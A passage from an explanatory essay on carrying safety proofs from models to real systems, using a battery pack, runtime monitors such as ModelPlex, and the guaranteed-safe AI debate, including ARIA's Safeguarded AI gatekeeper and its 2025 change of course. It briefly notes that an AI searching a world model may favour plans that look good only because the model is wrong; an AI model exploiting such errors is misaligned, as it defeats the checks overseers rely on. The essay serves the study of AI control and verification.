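$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=p_1+p_2-p_1p_2.$$

When every part must work, assuming that the parts fail independently usually makes little difference to the calculated probability of failure. For 100 parts that each fail with probability one in a thousand, adding the probabilities gives 10%, while assuming independence gives 9.5%.

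Backup systems are a different matter, because there the engineer multiplies probabilities of failure. Suppose a pack has two separate protections against overheating, each of which fails one time in a thousand:

| Relation between the failures | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of each protection's failures have a shared cause | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Unknown | up to 1 in 1,000 |

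A modest shared cause, such as a hot day, a common power supply or a faulty cell model used in both designs, makes both protections 100 times as likely to fail together. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the second protection does not improve the guaranteed figure.

For parts with random behaviour, Capucci and Myers define the joint behaviour by taking the independent product of the parts' probability distributions at each step. The parts can still influence each other through their connections, but within a step, the random events in one part are independent of those in another. An engineer can model a known shared cause as a separate part connected to both, but if nobody has thought of the cause, the calculation omits it and makes joint failures look rarer than they are.

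Small probabilities also add up over time, because an inductive argument needs every step to succeed. A model with ten exchanges per second goes through 360 million steps in 10,000 hours. If each step has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing, those probabilities sum to 36%.

Even a correct failure rate for one part may not apply once the part is connected. Suppose a pack exceeds 2 kW in 1% of runs when the coolant is above 27 °C and never at lower temperatures. If one bench test in a hundred uses coolant that warm, the supplier will measure a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. A cooler that always supplies coolant at 28 °C satisfies the pack's assumption, but the failure rate rises to 1 in 100. Probabilities are safe to combine only if they hold in every environment the contract allows, not just on average over the supplier's tests.

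## What a proof about the model says about the real system

Suppose a proof shows that the charging controller keeps every cell in the pack model below 55 °C. That theorem is about equations. A program has to solve the equations in finite steps, on a processor that keeps about 16 digits, and the answer then has to match a pack of real cells. In the earlier notation, $r$ is the real temperature, $x$ the exact solution and $\tilde x$ the computer's result. If $x_H$ is what the program would produce with perfect arithmetic, then

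$$|r-\tilde x|\le|r-x|+|x-x_H|+|x_H-\tilde x|.$$

We can prove limits on the last two terms, but we cannot calculate a limit on $|r-x|$ from the equations alone, because that term depends on the real pack.

### Computed sets that contain the exact solution

An ordinary solver returns one number per step, perhaps with an estimate of its error. A validated integrator returns a set and a proof that the exact solution lies inside it. Take the small uncooled pack from the earlier example, which starts at 25 °C. If $\theta$ is its temperature above 25 °C, it warms at a rate of

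$$\dot\theta=0.1+0.002\,\theta$$

degrees per second. For a step of 10 seconds, the integrator first guesses that $\theta$ stays between 0 and 1.1. In that range the rate lies between 0.1 and 0.1022, so $\theta$ can rise by at most 1.022 in 10 seconds. This is inside the guessed range, and a standard theorem then guarantees that the exact solution never leaves it.

The integrator can now tighten the result. By Taylor's theorem, $\theta$ after 10 seconds is 10 times the starting rate plus 50 times the second derivative at some moment during the step. The second derivative is 0.002 times the rate, so it lies between 0.0002 and 0.0002044, and the temperature lies between 26.0100 and 26.0103 °C. The exact value is 26.01007 °C. The same method handles uncertain inputs. If the starting heat is only known to be between 95 and 105 watts, the range widens to about 25.96 to 26.06 °C.

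These sets can also grow for reasons unrelated to the physics. When a frictionless mass bounces on a spring, its position and velocity trace out a circle on a graph. If the program stores the possible states as an upright square, then after an eighth of a turn it needs an upright square 1.41 times as wide to contain the tilted one. After a full turn in eight steps, the square is 16 times as wide, though the true set hasn't grown. Shorter steps increase this growth, up to a factor of about 535 per turn. Better integrators limit it by storing shapes that turn with the state.

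All this requires knowing the unit's equations. If the unit is a black box, an engineer instead needs a guaranteed limit on how fast its outputs change. For example, if a heat flow of 100 watts can't change by more than 10 watts per second, the thermal unit can allow for anything between 90 and 110 watts over the next second. The set then includes the error caused by the delay between exchanges. If a cell shorts between two exchanges, the heat flow changes faster than the limit allows, and the guarantee no longer holds.

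### From a proof to machine code

Rounding errors, though usually tiny, can break a proof. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program may reject a condition that holds exactly or accept one that fails. Interval arithmetic avoids this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. *Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification* presents a version built in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

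*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carries a safety proof down to the machine code for a small robot. The model has a top speed $V$ and a longest time $\Delta$ between decisions. The robot may drive only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least $V\Delta$, and otherwise it must stop. If $V$ is half a metre per second and $\Delta$ is a fifth of a second, the robot needs 10 centimetres. The software builds a wrapper around an unverified controller, and the wrapper replaces any command that breaks the rule. If the computed interval for the distance runs from 9.99 to 10.01 centimetres, the distance may be too short, so the robot stops.

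Each translation on the way to the processor comes with a proof, but the guarantee still depends on things that must be trusted. Bohrer and colleagues list about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two proof checkers, definitions that they translated between the two, the software that solves arithmetic problems, and the assumption that the unverified controller can't overwrite the wrapper's memory. The model must also match the physical robot closely enough. In the model, the robot stops instantly, which they consider accurate enough because the real robot drives slowly relative to its braking ability. The proof would still be valid for a faster robot, but it would be much less useful because the model would be less accurate.

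### Simple models that cover detailed ones

Proofs about detailed models often take too much computation, so engineers prove things about simpler ones. This is safe if the simple model is a sound abstraction, meaning that it allows a matching behaviour for everything the detailed model can do. It may also allow behaviour that never occurs in the detailed model. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for single steps. If a state of the simple model covers a state of the detailed model, and the detailed model can move to a new state, then the simple model must be able to move to a state that covers the new one.

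The heat model for a pack of eight cells has a useful abstraction that follows only the hottest cell. Heat conducted between cells can only leave the hottest one, so if no cell produces more than $P_{\max}$ and the coolant removes $h$ watts per degree from each, then

$$C\,\frac{dT_{\max}}{dt}\le P_{\max}-h\,(T_{\max}-T_c).$$

With $P_{\max}=10$ watts, $h=0.5$ watts per degree and coolant at 25 °C, a pack that starts below 45 °C stays below it. The engineer doesn't need to know how well heat passes between cells, one of the quantities Kitagawa and colleagues had to fit. The average temperature would be a poor quantity to bound, because one cell can burn while the average stays low.

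This bound still holds if a connection is measured badly, and even if a connection that only conducts heat is left out of the model. It fails if a connection makes a cell produce more than $P_{\max}$, for example by feeding current into a shorted cell from its neighbours. An abstraction is sound relative to the detailed model, so if that model omits the electrical path, the abstraction does too.

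### Conformance between a model and a machine

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the general point that a safety proof for a model carries over to the machine only as far as the model is adequate. Conformance turns "adequate" into a number. One common form requires that for every run of the real pack there is a run of the model, with the same inputs, that stays close to it. At each time $t$ there must be a time $t'$ with

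$$|t-t'|\le\tau,\qquad |r(t)-x(t')|\le b.$$

The timing allowance $\tau$ is needed because of jumps. If a real fuse blows 20 milliseconds later than the modelled one, the two currents differ greatly for those 20 milliseconds, even if the model is good. If every run of the model stays below 55 °C and $b$ is 5 degrees, the real cells stay below 60 °C. A requirement with a deadline must also allow for $\tau$.

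A single test can refute conformance. If a cell's temperature ends up 8 degrees away from anything the model allows, the bound of 5 degrees is wrong. Passing any finite number of tests can't prove conformance, because a pack can operate under infinitely many combinations of current, temperature and age, and an untested one could exceed the bound. A statistical estimate of the model discrepancy can't prove it either, because it describes the likely size of the error without setting a maximum.

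Tests can support a bound on the mismatch between the model and the real pack if the engineer adds an assumption. Suppose seven tests, with coolant at every fifth degree from 10 to 40 °C, all agree with the model within 3 degrees, and the mismatch can change by at most 0.2 degrees for each degree of coolant temperature. No coolant temperature in the range is more than 2.5 degrees from a tested one, so the mismatch is at most 3.5 degrees throughout. But the 0.2 limit is also a claim about the real pack, and thermal runaway is the kind of behaviour that violates it. In the 787 tests, for example, the failure in a grounded battery stayed contained when the battery was cool but spread when it was warmer. An engineer who varied only the temperature would also have learned nothing about the effect of grounding.

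### Checking the model while the system runs

Nobody knows the true system exactly, so nobody can prove that it fits the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks the system's behavior as it runs. If the system behaves as the verified model allows, the proof applies to that run. Otherwise, the proof guarantees nothing about what the system will do.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the level $x$, chooses a flow $f$ and runs again within $\Delta$ seconds. In the verified model, the flow can't exceed what would just fill the tank by then. From the proof, the software derives conditions that compare one measurement with the next:

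$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\Delta},\qquad x^+=x+ft,\qquad 0\le t\le\Delta.$$

Here $m$ is the tank's capacity, $t$ the time since the last decision and $x^+$ the new level. Neither level may be negative. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.4, and the controller runs every second. A flow of 0.5 litres per second is within the limit of 0.6, and the next reading should be 9.9. If it's 9.97, something is happening that the model doesn't include, such as a leaking valve. The comparison needs some slack, because no real sensor's readings would match the equation exactly.

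A simpler monitor would watch only the safety condition itself and react when the level reaches 10 litres, which is too late to prevent an overflow. Comparing readings can also come too late, since the first sign of trouble may be a full tank. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a check before each command. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.2 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.1 litres, so the program blocks it and uses a fallback from the verified model, such as closing the inlet. This protection is provable only if the deviation has a known limit. Without one, the monitor still reacts to what it measures, but it can't guarantee safety.

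A monitor has a big advantage over a review of the model because it checks the real pack, which includes even the connections nobody drew. A forgotten heat path can therefore show up as a mismatch between the readings and the model. But the comparison needs a value for every quantity that changes in the model, and a pack rarely has a sensor for the heat flowing from cell 5 to cell 6 or for the temperature in the middle of a cell. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to states that sensors can't fully measure. When sensors measure less, however, more explanations fit a given reading, so an unsafe pack may pass the check.

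### When the fallback comes too late

In UL's test of the 787 battery, a shorted cell heated by roughly 9 degrees per second for much of the first half minute. If a sensor on a nearby metal strip lagged by ten seconds, it would read about 90 degrees too low. The monitor would eventually detect a mismatch, but by then the program might have no command left that would help.

Semenov's model of a self-heating cell shows where that point lies. With a heating-to-cooling ratio of $d=0.36$, the cell can settle at about 6 °C above its surroundings. A second balance point lies at about 10 °C above them, and the cell runs away if anything pushes it past that point. Disconnecting the charger doesn't help then, because the heat comes from reactions inside the cell. A fallback that instantly doubles the cooling would move the point of no return to about 21 °C. The cell keeps warming while the sensor responds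 and the pump speeds up, so the monitor has to trigger below 21 °C by at least the amount of that warming. Above 21 °C, no verified fallback exists. Boeing's steel enclosure for the 787 battery, by contrast, does not depend on detection.

### Errors counted per step

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to carry a proof over to reality. Suppose an AI system meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ per step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

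$$(1-e)^n.$$

At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours. The table shows how small $e$ has to be over that time, and how long a test would have to run without a single error to support that value with 95% confidence:

| Error per step, $e$ | Guaranteed chance of success over a million steps | Error-free steps needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | 3 million | 3.5 days |
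| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 300 million | 11 months |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3 billion | 9.5 years |

Testing a thousand packs together would cut 9.5 years to three and a half days, but only if their errors were independent. Packs of one design, tested in one building in the same week, have too much in common for their errors to be independent. The formula also requires the error probability in each step to stay below $e$ whatever happened in earlier steps. Without that condition, the guaranteed probability of no error is only $1-ne$, which is zero in the first row and still 99.9% in the last.

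The bigger difficulty is that interface errors are mostly systematic. A missing equation is missing at every step, so the errors it causes are not independent from one step to the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model lacks some heat path and is therefore wrong at every step. The real chance of success is then at least 99% however long the pack runs, while the formula, with $e=0.01$, gives practically zero, which is far too pessimistic. Now suppose the missing path matters only when a cell shorts. Three billion steps without a short then provide no evidence about it, and the table's last row would be far too optimistic.

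The 787 fleet had two battery failures in nine days. By the second, it had flown less than 52,000 hours, or fewer than 1.9 billion steps at ten steps a second. If each failure counts as one wrong step, the safety assessment was wrong slightly more than once in a billion steps. For a single aircraft over 28 hours, that rate gives the 99.9% in the last row.

The error rate can also depend on the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that conditions will shift after release, because powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before. An AI that uses a model to search for the best plan may also favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong. An error rate measured while people ran the pack could therefore be lower than the rate after an AI replaces them.

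### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if somebody built them successfully. The right-hand column applies their levels to the battery pack:

| Level | World model | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past charging records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts cell temperatures |
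| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Many candidate heat models, weighted by data |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Heat equations that battery engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations proved to cover every heat path physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A limit on the charger's commands, whatever the cells do |

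A single system can mix levels, with stronger models for its machinery and weaker ones for the people around it. The ranking is based on how each model was produced and doesn't measure how well two models fit together. Experts could audit a cell model and a cooling model separately, and both would deserve level 3, even if nobody had checked the sign of the current between them.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a research fellow at the University of York, explains that most learned world models aim to predict, while a safety argument also requires knowing what happens when someone changes the conditions. This weakness applies mainly to the lower levels. In a battery pack's records, for example, the pump runs fastest when the cells are hottest. A model could use that pattern to predict temperature well and still be wrong about what happens when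 the pump fails. Zou adds that operating limits and uncertainty bounds are often kept outside the model, and that the simulator, the monitor and the written safety argument may each contain different versions of them. Zou proposes "Structural Causal World Models" as a remedy, but the article only announces them.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Critics of the proposal focus on the gap between the model and the world. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software is free of certain bugs, but nobody has proved that a lander will land. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but they have no proof that the cars won't crash. Critics argue that a model covering the gravest threats, such as an engineered virus or large-scale manipulation, would have to include human bodies and minds, along with data about their starting state that nobody can collect. AI good enough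 to build such models might arrive only when the danger does. A proof also doesn't show that the customer's machine matches the one it describes. Without continual inspection, the customer can't rule out a defect or a hidden change to the hardware.

Supporters answer that a model can be true without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 °C" is useful even if nobody knows the exact temperature. They propose guarantees for limited periods, switching to a simpler controller if the proof for the next period isn't ready in time. They also limit their proposals to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids, and exclude open-ended conversation. A machine that makes DNA, for instance, could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and no one would have to simulate a human body. They propose cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware to address the worry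 about altered machines.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a model can be accurate enough to find one plan that works and still not be accurate enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every route to harm. The AI's own model might also be one that no person could audit. Their other argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

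They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models, but it gives less support to proofs, because most of the improvement came from calculations with generous safety margins.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can build models that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. For example, a battery model that allows any temperature is sound, but no controller can satisfy a safety limit under that model. Critics also complain that supporters describe narrow applications when asked whether the method is feasible, but general dangers when asked why it matters.

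### How the answers fare with interface errors

Putting uncertainty into the model works well when parameter values are in doubt. A 5% drop in heat transfer was enough to make the self-heating cell run away, so a verifier that allowed for such a drop would correctly fail to certify the cell. But modeling uncertainty this way can't make up for a connection that every candidate model omits. If they all treat the cells as electrically separate from the airframe, no weighting of the candidates will account for the ground wire that connects the cells to the airframe.

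Overapproximation, or allowing for more behaviour than can really occur, handles timing errors and unknown conduction, as in the examples above. Stronger feedback in the loop makes the resulting bounds looser, because it amplifies the uncertainty too. If the engineer knows only that the loop gain lies between 0.8 and 1.0, the possible warming has no upper limit, and a valid guarantee excludes nothing. A real pack with strong feedback could be safe and still fail such a test.

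Narrowing the claim avoids many interfaces, but it can also leave out the failure that matters. An engineer could prove that the charger never overcharges the battery while saying almost nothing about heat. Boeing's assessment of the 787 battery also concentrated on overcharging, but the fire in Boston began with a short circuit inside a cell, so the battery could have burned even if a proof about the charger had been correct and complete. The approved list for DNA has a similar limit, because its guarantee depends on how well the board chooses what goes on the list.

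Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, treat the interface as the main problem. In the vehicles and robots they consider, a large neural network turns camera images into a list of objects for a planner. If the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, the car can hit someone even if the planner's reasoning is formally correct. They want every value that crosses such a boundary to carry its units, coordinate system, uncertainty and range of validity, and components to report "unknown" instead of guessing. With those labels, software could have caught Schiaparelli's negative altitude. The labels would not help if the network missed a pedestrian and reported an empty road with a small uncertainty.

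Under Zheng and colleagues' plan, the neural network proposes actions, and a monitor either allows them or hands control to a simpler, verified controller. They acknowledge that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or take too long to check, so no monitor can track them. Engineers also have to set many of the thresholds from tests, so these provide evidence rather than guarantees. There is no accepted method for combining proofs, test results and field data into one claim about the whole system, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing them to a single score. Their paper is a research agenda, so it contains no measurements of how well the combination would work.

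### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt described here to build such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI-built system that lets another AI act only if a proof shows that the risk stays below a set limit. The proof would have to cover every plausible starting condition, because a finite set of tests gives little confidence about the conditions left out. In one sample specification, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

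The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce controllers that those tools could verify, and a demonstration in a real operation such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to work together, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a new vaccine changes the course of an epidemic. These interfaces are harder to check than those in a battery pack, because no conservation law relates infections to megawatts and engineers therefore couldn't compare the power on the two sides.

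In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected for a year and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme would also broaden from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other fields. Dalrymple later became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

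Ammann reports in the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, that £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to the tools instead. A second reason for the new course is that timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives the difficulty of modelling physical systems as a reason for the change.

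Cybersecurity comes first, partly because AI is making attacks easier and partly because verification has already succeeded there. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. One candidate for the new programme is a verified firewall for connections to power grids and water systems. A proof about a firewall still depends on a model of the hardware, but people designed that hardware to follow written rules, which is not true of a lithium-ion cell.

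The thesis still includes physical systems as a later goal. Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. He suggests instead training a second network as a certificate, something like a learned Lyapunov function, that a small trusted program can check. The thesis also keeps monitoring during operation as an extra layer of defence, which makes sense only if the models might be wrong.

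For scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, Ammann writes that the work may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The thesis doesn't define consistency in detail, but a natural reading is that the parts of a model should not contradict one another or the available evidence. Engineers could check much of this formally, and the checks would catch real faults. For example, the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground file disagreed with the figures from the spacecraft for months.

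Making models agree with each other is much easier than making them agree with the real system. In NERC's survey of inverter-based power plants, the owners' two sources of model data nearly always gave the same voltage settings, but those settings often did not match the equipment.
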